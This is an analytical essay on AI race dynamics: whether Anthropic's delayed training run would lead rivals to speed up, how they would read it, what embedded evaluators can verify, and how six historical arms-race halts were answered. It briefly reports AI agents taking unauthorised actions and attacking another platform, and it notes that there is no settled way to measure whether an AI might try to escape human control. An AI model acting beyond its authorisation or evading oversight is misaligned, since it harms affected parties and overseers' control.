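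Suppose that abandoning every precaution would save a team five months. A four-month lead then counts as 0.8 in the model. If e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If a pause cuts the lead to three months, the risk rises to 40%, and if the rival also works 10% faster, it rises to 43%. If e = 0.5, the leader chooses complete safety unless its lead falls below two and a half months, so neither the pause nor the rival's extra speed would create any risk.

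In this model, a pause can be dangerous even if the rival never overtakes, because the leader has to cut precautions to stay ahead. But the result assumes that the leader gained nothing from the month it lost. If the security and alignment work that Anthropic planned for its delay made its later models safer, it would offset some or all of the added risk. In the example with e = 1, the work would have to halve the remaining risk to bring it back to 20%. Whether six weeks of safety work can do that is an empirical question outside the model.

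Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In their model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a larger μ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking. The table shows the risk of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the teams know | μ = 2, e = 1 | μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
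|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, whereas teams that know everyone's take risks whenever the top two are close, even if both are strong. Sharing this information can still make a race safer than keeping it private if enmity between teams is low and skill matters little.

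A visible slowdown may give away some of this information. If a company explains its pause by describing what its unreleased models can do, or how small its lead is, its rivals can better judge whether a burst of risk-taking would put them ahead. Keeping quiet would avoid that problem but would conflict with Osgood's advice to make concessions easy to verify. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

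The model is very simple, with one winner, no second chance, and equal enmity among all the teams. A real company could lose one product cycle and recover, so it has less reason to gamble than a team in the model. The model describes a company better the more its managers believe that the next AI system will decide everything.

### What could stop a rival from catching up

A rival already using all its chips and researchers can't respond to a pause by using more. It could order more computing power, but new data centres take far longer than six weeks to build. At least over short periods, this is a good objection to the claim that pauses make rivals accelerate. Grossman and Shapiro's simulations are consistent with it, since in them competition raises speeds less when extra speed is very expensive.

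A rival with no spare chips can still take more risk. It can cut its safety testing from four weeks to two and release a model two weeks earlier. It could also move chips from serving customers to training, if it were willing to lose some sales. So a rival at full speed may be unable to do more research but still able to take more risk, the response that most worried Armstrong and his colleagues.

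Another objection is that some followers have less to copy when the leader slows down. They study the leader's products and publications, and some train their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

The rules of Kassab and Xie's experiment illustrate how a follower that learns from the leader can be slowed by the leader's pause and still catch up. If both players choose high effort, each gains three points per round, including one for learning from the other. If the leader stops, the follower loses that extra point and gains only two. It then takes longer to reach any given score, but it closes the gap by two points per round, whereas before the gap stayed the same.

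A pause by the leader may also take a while to slow its followers. A follower four months behind still has roughly four months of the leader's work to learn from, provided the leader has published or released it. Delaying a new pretraining run leaves all existing models available to copy. Withholding a finished model should slow distillers sooner, because it removes the model they would have copied next.

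Knowledge also spreads when people change jobs. Franco and Filson cite research that counted about 40 disk-drive companies started by former employees of existing firms over 20 years, roughly a quarter of all entrants. They found that these companies used what their founders had learned at their previous employers. A pause doesn't stop experienced staff from leaving an AI company, and it might encourage those who want to work at the frontier to go.

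### What happens when the race resumes

Even if no rival speeds up during a pause, developers could end up closer together. Siegler compared the AI slowdown of summer 2026 to the period in a Formula 1 race when drivers must stay behind a safety car and may not overtake. He added that the comparison was imperfect because the labs had no formal agreement to slow down. It is still useful because cars that were far apart bunch up behind a safety car, and the leader has lost most of its advantage when racing resumes.

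Whether a pause narrows the gaps between AI developers depends on what it restricts. Suppose one company is four months behind the leader and another is eight months behind. If all three stop work for six months, the gaps don't change. But if they agree only that nobody may go beyond the leader's current level for six months, the second company catches up after four months and waits, and the third ends the pause two months behind. Both gaps shrink even though everyone keeps the agreement and nobody works faster.

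A one-sided pause can leave two rivals nearly level if it ends before the one behind overtakes. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, firms race hardest when they are level near the finish. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, two exactly equal teams that know each other's capabilities take no precautions. If these models are roughly right, a pause might bring a few months of caution followed by a more dangerous race. Advocates of a pause need to explain what will be different when it ends, such as better safety techniques or a new agreement between the companies.

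Companies that are level might find such an agreement easier to reach. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could choose their research spending jointly. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate at the beginning than those who started apart. But they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish, so companies that had drawn level would probably need to agree early and find a way to enforce the agreement.

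The leader can limit how much rivals catch up by using the pause to improve its methods and plan a better training run. But the more progress it recovers this way, the less the pause slows AI development. If the AI Futures Project is right that Anthropic's delay will barely postpone dangerous capabilities, the delay probably has not reduced Anthropic's lead by much either.

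## What does a competitor conclude from seeing a pause?

How a rival responds to a pause depends on why it thinks the leader paused. A rival that believes the leader found a danger in its models has a reason to check its own, while one that believes the leader has run out of chips has a reason to hurry. The leader will usually explain the pause, but a company that paused for an embarrassing reason might well give the same explanation as one that paused for a good reason.

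A pause has at least five plausible explanations: concern about safety, a technical failure, a shortage of computing power, a wish to keep competitors from advancing, and a wish for good publicity. More than one can apply at once.

### A safety decision or a technical failure

A rival that believes the leader slowed down for safety reasons should look for the same danger in its own models, which is easier when the leader has described a particular fault. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Other developers could test their models for similar behaviour, but the November delay gave them nothing so specific to look for.

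Amodei thinks the underlying problems are common to the industry. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei also says the more than 18,000 security flaws Anthropic found and fixed in its own systems are typical of what AI tools are uncovering elsewhere.

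Mathur reports some evidence that Anthropic's concern is sincere. The company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others. Unlike a press statement, these moves slow the company down. However, a company whose training run had stalled for some other reason would also have engineers to spare. The moves will be stronger evidence if those employees stay in safety work after the run begins.

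The leader may instead have paused because a new training method didn't work. A rival using the same method should test it cheaply before spending more, while a rival using a different method can carry on, perhaps faster. But the leader would have a reason to hide the failure. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

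Outsiders might suspect a technical failure if the leader redesigned the delayed model or was vague about the conditions for resuming work. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled (also covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*) counts against this explanation. But those gains could have come from later training stages, so they don't rule out trouble with a new approach to pretraining.

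### How drug companies interpret a competitor's failure

When a competitor drops a project, the remaining firms face less competition, but they also have reason to think their own approach is less likely to work. Suppose a firm must spend another 40 to finish a project with a 50% chance of earning 100, so it expects to gain 10. A competitor then abandons a similar project, which raises what the firm could earn to 130. If the firm now puts its own chance of success at 35%, it still expects to gain 5.5 and should continue. If it puts the chance below about 31%, it should stop.

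Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, tested which effect is stronger using 10,639 drug projects that were in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is typically the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger sorted competing projects by whether they targeted the same disease and whether they acted on the body in the same way. He compared how often firms dropped projects shortly after a competitor's failure with how often they dropped projects at a similar stage without such news.

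| Competitor's failed project | Rate at which firms dropped their own |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same mechanism | Rose by 18% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | Did not change on average |

When a competitor's drug failed, what firms learned about the technology mattered more than the loss of a competitor. Most firms still carried on. They dropped about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so even twice that rate would leave nearly all of them running. Krieger found that less competition encouraged firms to persist only when there were already few competitors and the failed drug worked differently from theirs.

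One company's failed drug can lead competitors to stop their own trials. After Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacodastat had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of its own drug, which worked in a similar way, and cited Incyte's failure as the reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another such drug. Similar drugs might also fail at about the same time without companies learning from each other, but Krieger checked for this in several ways and concluded that it didn't explain his results.

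Frontier AI companies mostly build the same kind of model for the same customers, so they most resemble the firms in the first row of the table. A rival that attributes a pause to technical failure should therefore become more cautious. But a rival that has nearly finished its own model may not react much, since firms in the final stage of drug trials responded less to any news about competitors.

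The comparison has limits, though. Drug companies register their trials publicly and usually announce when they abandon a drug, so competitors know a project has ended and often know why. The firms in Krieger's study were giving up on projects, whereas a company that pauses expects to resume. Krieger also measured only whether competitors stopped, not whether those that continued worked faster.

### A shortage of computing power

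A leading developer may pause because it doesn't have enough chips to train a new model and serve its customers at the same time. A rival that believes this should keep developing its own models, and it could pursue the customers the leader can't serve. It might also try to buy the chips the leader is waiting for.

Outsiders can look for signs that a company is rationing computing power. A company that postponed a training run for safety reasons would have computing power to spare, which it could use to train other models or offer customers higher usage limits. A company short of chips would be more likely to tighten those limits, raise prices or buy capacity elsewhere.

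The only hint of a computing shortage at Anthropic is weak. In *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that Elon Musk's company xAI was close to the frontier, since it had sold a large part of its computing power to Anthropic. If the commenter is right about the sale, Anthropic needed more computing power than it had, but that is true of almost any AI company whose business is growing quickly.

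A security decision can create a shortage of suitable chips. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If the postponed run had to wait for space on one of them, Anthropic's higher security standards would have caused the shortage.

### An attempt to hold competitors in place

A rival may suspect that the leader wants everyone to stop while it is ahead. That would give it reason to keep working and to oppose any rule that would make it stop. Several smaller companies voiced this suspicion about an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, after Amodei and other executives called for one.

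David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that under a freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Toronto AI company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the labs with the most computing power and capital. The San Francisco AI company Perplexity urged scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position.

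All three organisations compete with the frontier developers, so they have an interest in opposing a slowdown. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, made a similar argument. He said that when powerful companies lock out competitors, those competitors must either sell themselves to one of the companies or go out of business.

These critics object to a freeze that binds everyone, so their objections are not evidence that a one-sided delay is a trap. A one-sided delay is different because it gives competitors a chance to catch up.

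The suspicion is more reasonable when a company slows down alone and asks lawmakers to bind the others, as Anthropic did in November. Tech Trenches, the programmer's blog that criticised the delay, argued that Anthropic, which had just sold shares in an $81 billion offering, could easily afford the testing, evaluators and waiting periods that Amodei wants the law to require. A company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with a fraction of the money. But the law would apply only at or near the frontier, so a company six months behind might not face those costs until it had nearly caught up.

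Amodei gave the critics some support in September when he wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He could fairly reply that few companies would agree to a slowdown if it meant losing their position. The best evidence that a leader wasn't trying to protect its position would be continuing its pause while competitors overtook it.

A rival that believes the leader's pause is sincere may still hesitate to match it openly. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies had made an illegal deal to slow AI development. A rival might worry that publicly matching a pause would add evidence for such a lawsuit.

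### Publicity, cheap talk and costly signals

If the leader mainly wants credit for being responsible, a rival has no reason to change its research, though it might make an announcement of its own. Tech Trenches suggests this may be the motive, noting that Amodei's essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares and that the company's warnings this year have all come close to a product launch or a financing event. The blog says it has no proof that the timing was deliberate.

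The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic launched a model on 22 September, filed its public prospectus on 26 October, launched two more models on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days from Amodei's first essay on pacing through his second, 69 fall within eleven days of at least one of those events, so an essay published on a random day in that period would have had an 86% chance of looking just as well timed.

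Investors would probably have sold Anthropic's shares if they thought it had suffered a serious setback. Eli Lilly's shares, for example, fell 10.5% in a day when it announced that an Alzheimer's drug had failed a late-stage trial, according to Krieger. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy them that day, so it isn't clear how much the essay contributed.

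Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can help people who want the same outcome, such as two drivers deciding who goes first, but it is less useful between rivals. Even in the assurance game, a company that races does better if its rival holds back, so a leader that secretly plans to race has a good reason to promise restraint.

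A rival can learn more from a leader's sacrifice than from an announcement that any leader would make. Suppose the rival thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the leader is sincere. The announcement should leave that estimate unchanged. But if 60% of sincere leaders would make a particular sacrifice and only 10% of opportunists would, seeing it should raise the estimate to 75%, which is above the two-thirds threshold that justifies restraint in the assurance game.

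### A delay whose original date nobody saw

An opportunist could claim credit for a delay by inventing one, or by making a real one that barely set it back. An announcement is convincing evidence of sincerity only if both tactics would leave the opportunist worse off.

Suppose the credit is worth 10 to the company, and there is a 20% chance that someone will expose an invented delay. Lying is worthwhile if the penalty for exposure is 30, because the expected penalty is only 6, but not if the penalty is 100, because the expected penalty is then 20.

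The legal risk of a false prospectus makes the second case more plausible for Anthropic. The company also mentioned the delay in its risk factors, the part of a prospectus that warns investors what could go wrong, and said there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. That would be a strange place to publicize an invented delay, so a rival can be fairly confident that the delay was real.

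A competitor should be less confident about the reason for the delay. Suppose the credit for delaying is worth 10 to any company, and a sincere company also values the extra safety work at 15. An opportunist will accept a real delay if it loses less than 10, but only a sincere company will accept a loss between 10 and 25. If the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, Anthropic's loss may be too small to fall in that range, in which case an opportunist would have accepted the delay too.

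The prospectus also gives a narrower reason than Amodei's essay does. It says Anthropic postponed the run to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. Preventing theft protects the public, since a thief could misuse the model, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision.

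### What embedded evaluators could confirm

An outside evaluator working inside the company could answer some of these questions. In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. An evaluator with enough access could check when a company had planned to start a training run and whether it moved the chips to other work. These checks would reveal an invented delay and make a shortage of computing power much easier to recognise.

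Anthropic has kept much of its promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work with employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

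Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR is allowed to question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR's team was at work before November, when the delayed run was originally due to start, so its members may have been able to see the schedule. Rivals would learn the schedule only if METR published it, which could be difficult because Anthropic says it can't publicly share information about computing power and training.

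In an earlier review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had redacted much of the evidence to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. Anthropic therefore most wants to hide the details from the same competitors that a pause is supposed to reassure.

That review began before Amodei's September promise, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on X that it was separate from the embedded evaluators. The new terms allow narrower redactions, at least on paper, so METR may be able to publish more than the earlier review suggests.

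OpenAI has done less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI safety. Apollo will send six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

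The assessors have limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

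OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. He called it an excellent sign that OpenAI later published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text.

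The four organisations will mostly examine how OpenAI's models behave and whether its safeguards work. METR's part could reveal the most about a pause. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will focus on the company's largest RL run, so it would probably notice if that run stopped. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of its finished models, so it would be much less likely to notice.

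Even with full access, a small team can't examine everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Six people should be able to check when a training run began, but they would find it much harder to confirm that no one had used a new model for capabilities research during Anthropic's 14-day wait.

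Evaluators would also struggle to judge whether a company had good reason to pause or had done enough to resume. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that it is too early to discuss verifying such commitments, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An evaluator could confirm that Anthropic started its run in January without being able to judge whether it was safe to start.

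## Have one-sided halts in arms races been matched?

Governments have sometimes stopped building or testing weapons and waited to see what their rivals would do. Historians can now read some of the files, so they can explain those rivals' responses better than outsiders can yet explain the responses of AI companies. Of six prominent halts, rivals matched two within weeks and carried on despite three. In the sixth case, the rivals agreed to join after five months, but the side that had halted first broke the shared moratorium almost three years later. A rival's own needs and fears usually explain its choice better than the halt does.

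### Three attempts to stop nuclear tests

The Soviet Union, which was probably behind, made the first attempt at the end of March 1958, when it announced that it was halting nuclear tests without waiting for anyone else. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, describes the political pressure this put on Washington at a time when people around the world feared radioactive fallout. President Eisenhower wanted to improve America's image, but senior Pentagon officials thought the country had to keep testing to stay ahead.

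Eisenhower waited five months. He and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first agreed to let scientists study whether each side could detect the other's cheating. The scientists concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same.

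All three countries then ran last-minute tests before talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union had therefore abandoned its one-sided halt within about six months, and a mutual moratorium followed. It held for 34 months while the negotiators argued about inspections. The Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, and the Soviets at first insisted on what amounted to a veto over them. Incorrect new American data made agreement more difficult by suggesting that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had said.

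The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Six days later, American intelligence agencies assessed its motives in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), published by the U.S. State Department. They thought the Soviet military had a growing technical need for tests, probably most urgently to develop defences against missiles. Khrushchev also wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. When it didn't, they decided to go ahead, probably in late July, after many months of preparing a test site.

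The agencies were guessing at an adversary's thinking, but Burr and Montford, writing four decades later, also point to the Berlin crisis and pressure from the Soviet military. The Pentagon and the American weapons laboratories had been pressing for tests too. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found, however, that the British government was very reluctant to resume testing and that neither its military nor its atomic scientists lobbied hard for it. Britain resumed anyway, in partnership with the United States.

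The moratorium may have postponed more tests than it prevented. The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so they averaged more than 50 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, even with two quiet years. From 1953 to 1958, they and Britain had averaged about 39 atmospheric tests a year. The comparison is rough because the later figure includes underground tests. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, classes the moratorium as partly successful and then a failure.

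Kennedy made a narrower offer on 10 June 1963. He said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume. He called this no substitute for a binding treaty but hoped it would help achieve one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty on 5 August.

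The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on Kennedy's speech records that Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. Osgood and others treated the episode as a success for his method of taking small steps and inviting the other side to match them. But the process began before the halt. The Arms Control Association points out that Khrushchev had already accepted a proposal for high-level talks in Moscow, which Kennedy announced in the speech.

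Khrushchev had other reasons to agree. Harriman reported that Khrushchev was most concerned with his quarrel with the Chinese Communists and hoped to use the treaty to isolate China, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the treaty talks. The Cuban Missile Crisis the previous year had also made both governments more interested in a test ban. Burr and Montford say that secret messages between the leaders, followed by the speech, "broke the ice". Khrushchev had rejected a limited ban until late spring, so the speech may well have affected his timing.

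Neither side had to give up much. Both could keep testing underground, and a ban that left out underground tests needed no inspectors on Soviet territory. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that his country was relatively weak. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on conditions that included further testing and better monitoring. The Americans also hedged. Eight days after Kennedy's speech, officials met about test preparations and made decisions about overseas atmospheric tests, among other subjects, according to a document list published by the U.S. State Department.

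The two countries went on to make reciprocal cuts in their production of nuclear material for weapons, their defence budgets and their troops in Central Europe, according to the Belfer Center. Russia Matters notes that they consulted informally before announcing each step, but did not negotiate the steps in detail or verify them. These later cuts are better evidence for Osgood's theory than the treaty, because they did not result from formal negotiations.

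Mikhail Gorbachev's test moratorium of 1985 to 1987 followed Osgood's rules more closely than Kennedy's halt had, but the United States refused to join. Gorbachev announced it in advance, started it on schedule on 6 August 1985, invited Washington to join and extended it several times despite the refusal. Osgood had also advised making each step easy to verify, and in December Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union. Time reported that the Reagan administration, which had dismissed the moratorium as propaganda, suddenly began listening.

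The United States still didn't stop testing. Reagan had said at the start that the country lagged behind in perfecting sophisticated weapons and would join a permanent ban only after it had caught up, NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* (1985) reported. Instead, he offered to let a Soviet team watch a test in Nevada. The Nuclear Museum says joining would have halted development of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned shield against missiles. When Gorbachev extended the moratorium again in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said a moratorium was not in American security interests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986).

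The Americans had some reason to be suspicious. In a report now held by the Reagan Library (1986), government analysts who studied Soviet broadcasts concluded that Gorbachev's August announcement seemed aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. But a leader who sincerely wanted a test ban might have appealed to the same critics. The evidence that the United States wanted to keep testing is much stronger than the evidence that it misjudged Gorbachev.

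Game theorists call this situation deadlock. At least one side prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint, so reassurance can't help. Evangelista (2011), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, found a similar problem in earlier talks. By May 1955 the superpowers were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but declassified documents indicate that the United States did not want an agreement. An observer who assumed both sides wanted a deal would have blamed mistrust for the lack of one.

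### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and dismantle its army's tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for battlefields. He also promised to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later (Klotz, Koch and Miller, 2011, *Unfinished Business*).

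Bush acted alone but challenged the Soviet Union to do something comparable. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls such measures "unilateral-reciprocal". Bush made further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, responded the next day. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest cut the country had made in so short a time.

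The Soviets could see some of what the Americans did. By the end of the day after Bush's speech, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert (Koch 2012, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*). But the pledges on tactical weapons were not legally binding, and neither country could verify that the other was keeping them (Corin, *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*).

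Gorbachev probably had his own strong reason to agree. The Soviet Union was months from collapse, and its leaders feared losing control of tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, call this a paramount concern and say that Moscow's reasons closely matched Washington's. The American announcement can explain why Gorbachev acted that week and in that form, but he might have withdrawn many of the weapons anyway.

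It helped that American officials contacted Gorbachev shortly before the announcement. He was cautious but positive, and according to Koch, he even approved Bush's plan to say publicly that he was optimistic about the Soviet response. Contacting the other side first lets a country learn whether it has a willing partner before it commits itself in public.

The 1991 initiatives only partly fit Osgood's theory. Bush acted first and invited reciprocation, but he began with sweeping steps rather than the small ones Osgood recommended. Fuhrmann and Early, in *Following START*, argue that the initiatives cannot be fully explained without Bush himself and his willingness to accept risk. Another president facing the same Soviet government might not have acted.

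### Halts that didn't slow the rival

Britain lost its large naval lead over Germany in 1906, when the new British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* made every earlier design obsolete and gave Germany an opening, as Sandhaus explains in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*. That same year, Britain's new Liberal government cut the number of dreadnoughts it would start building from four to three, according to Hansard's record of the parliamentary debate, *Navy Estimates, 1906-7*.

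Germany didn't reciprocate. Its 1906 navy law provided for three large ships a year, and its 1908 law raised that to four. The 1914-1918-Online encyclopedia article *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) describes a methodical build-up that the Imperial Naval Office managed carefully, with support from the emperor and much of the public.

The order of events suggests that the British cut didn't cause the German expansion. In March 1906, months before Britain announced its reduction, a member of Parliament asked the prime minister about Germany's decision to enlarge its navy. The prime minister answered that the increase depended on what the German government thought its empire and commerce needed (Hansard, 1906). Even after cutting one ship, Britain started as many large ships that year as Germany planned to, so Germany had little evidence that Britain was giving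 up.

The cut may still have made Britain's position feel less secure. *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914*, a page for schools on the website History Learning, counts seven new German dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in 1908 and 1909 and five British ones. Britain still led by twelve to seven in total, but the Admiralty feared that Germany was ordering ships in secret and collecting materials early to build faster than Britain could respond. In 1909 the government agreed to build eight more, though it at first described four of them as contingent on need. By 1914, on the same count, Britain led by 38 to 24.

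The United States went much further on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon ended its programme for making biological weapons. Over the next few years it destroyed its stocks while American and foreign journalists watched. Britain proposed a treaty banning these weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971. It signed the treaty in April 1972 and secretly built the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme in the world.

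Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives distrust of Nixon's decision to end the American program as one reason the Soviet Union didn't end its own. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation through former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and he complained that the visit was superficial. At mandatory briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that American work was continuing. Senior intelligence officers almost certainly knew this was untrue, but Zilinskas thinks they may not have told decision-makers.

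Other causes were probably more important. The Soviet Union was far behind the West in genetics, which the government had suppressed for decades, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. Interviewees told Zilinskas and his co-author that Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in biological weapons and used them to win support. Soviet officers believed that the United States was ahead in overall military strength, and also considered using biological weapons in a war with China. They thought they could sign the treaty and break it in secret.

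Nixon's halt may even have strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted to stop. Some people in the defence ministry thought the biological weapons programme was ineffective and unnecessary alongside nuclear weapons. The American decision that biological weapons were not militarily useful supported their case. Yefim Smirnov, the general who directed the programme, probably countered it by claiming that the Americans had only moved their work into companies and universities. Someone who expects deception can interpret almost any visible halt this way.

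Zilinskas had to infer much of this, since the Soviet documents remain classified and the scientists he interviewed weren't cleared to know how the leaders reached their decision. He could date the decision only to sometime between 1969 and 1971. We therefore can't rule out that the Soviet Union would have expanded its programme even if Nixon had continued his.

### What separates the cases

The table lists the six cases in order. The judgements about who was ahead are approximate, because a country could lead in one respect and trail in another.

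| Halt | Was the halting side ahead? | What could the rival see? | What did the rival do? | How far does the halt explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain builds fewer battleships, 1906–08 | Yes, but its old lead had lost most of its value | Cuts announced in Parliament | Germany raised its building rate | Very little |
| Soviet Union stops nuclear tests, 1958 | Probably not | Most atmospheric tests, fewer underground ones | The US and Britain joined; the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961 | It put pressure on the US to join |
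| US stops atmospheric tests, 1963 | Probably | Nearly all atmospheric tests | The Soviet Union signed a partial ban | Partly, alongside existing talks and the quarrel with China |
| US gives up biological weapons, 1969 | Yes, in the science | Destruction of stocks, but not whether secret work continued | The Soviet Union signed a ban and secretly expanded | Little; distrust helped the programme's supporters |
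| Soviet Union stops all nuclear tests, 1985–87 | In some weapons, according to Reagan | Most tests, with inspectors on offer | The US kept testing | Hardly at all; the US wanted tests |
| US withdraws tactical weapons, 1991 | Probably, as the Soviet Union was collapsing | Bombers off alert, but not every warhead | The Soviet Union made similar pledges | Probably its timing and form |

Verification doesn't explain which halts rivals matched. The United States didn't match Gorbachev's 1985 halt in nuclear testing even though he offered inspections, whereas in 1991 he matched American pledges that he couldn't verify. Verification matters more for how long restraint lasts and whether anyone notices when it ends. The 1963 nuclear test ban covered tests that other countries could detect from a distance. Western governments couldn't detect the Soviet biological weapons programme that way, and it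 stayed hidden until a scientist defected in 1989.

The halting side's lead doesn't reliably predict whether its rival will match the halt, either. Rivals matched the leading country's halt in 1963 and 1991 but not in 1906 or 1969. A rival that believes it is behind does seem to have a reason to continue. Reagan said so openly, and Soviet officers in about 1970 held a similar view of their own position. But the Soviet Union was also weaker in 1963 and 1991, and it agreed to restraint both times.

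The explanation that best fits these cases is that rivals matched a halt when they had little need for the halted activity. In 1963 both superpowers could continue their weapons research underground, and in 1991 tactical nuclear weapons had become a danger to the Soviet government itself. In the other cases, the rival still wanted the activity. The United States wanted nuclear tests in 1985 to develop missile defences, as the Soviet military had in 1961. Germany wanted a larger fleet, and Soviet scientists and officers wanted modern biotechnology.

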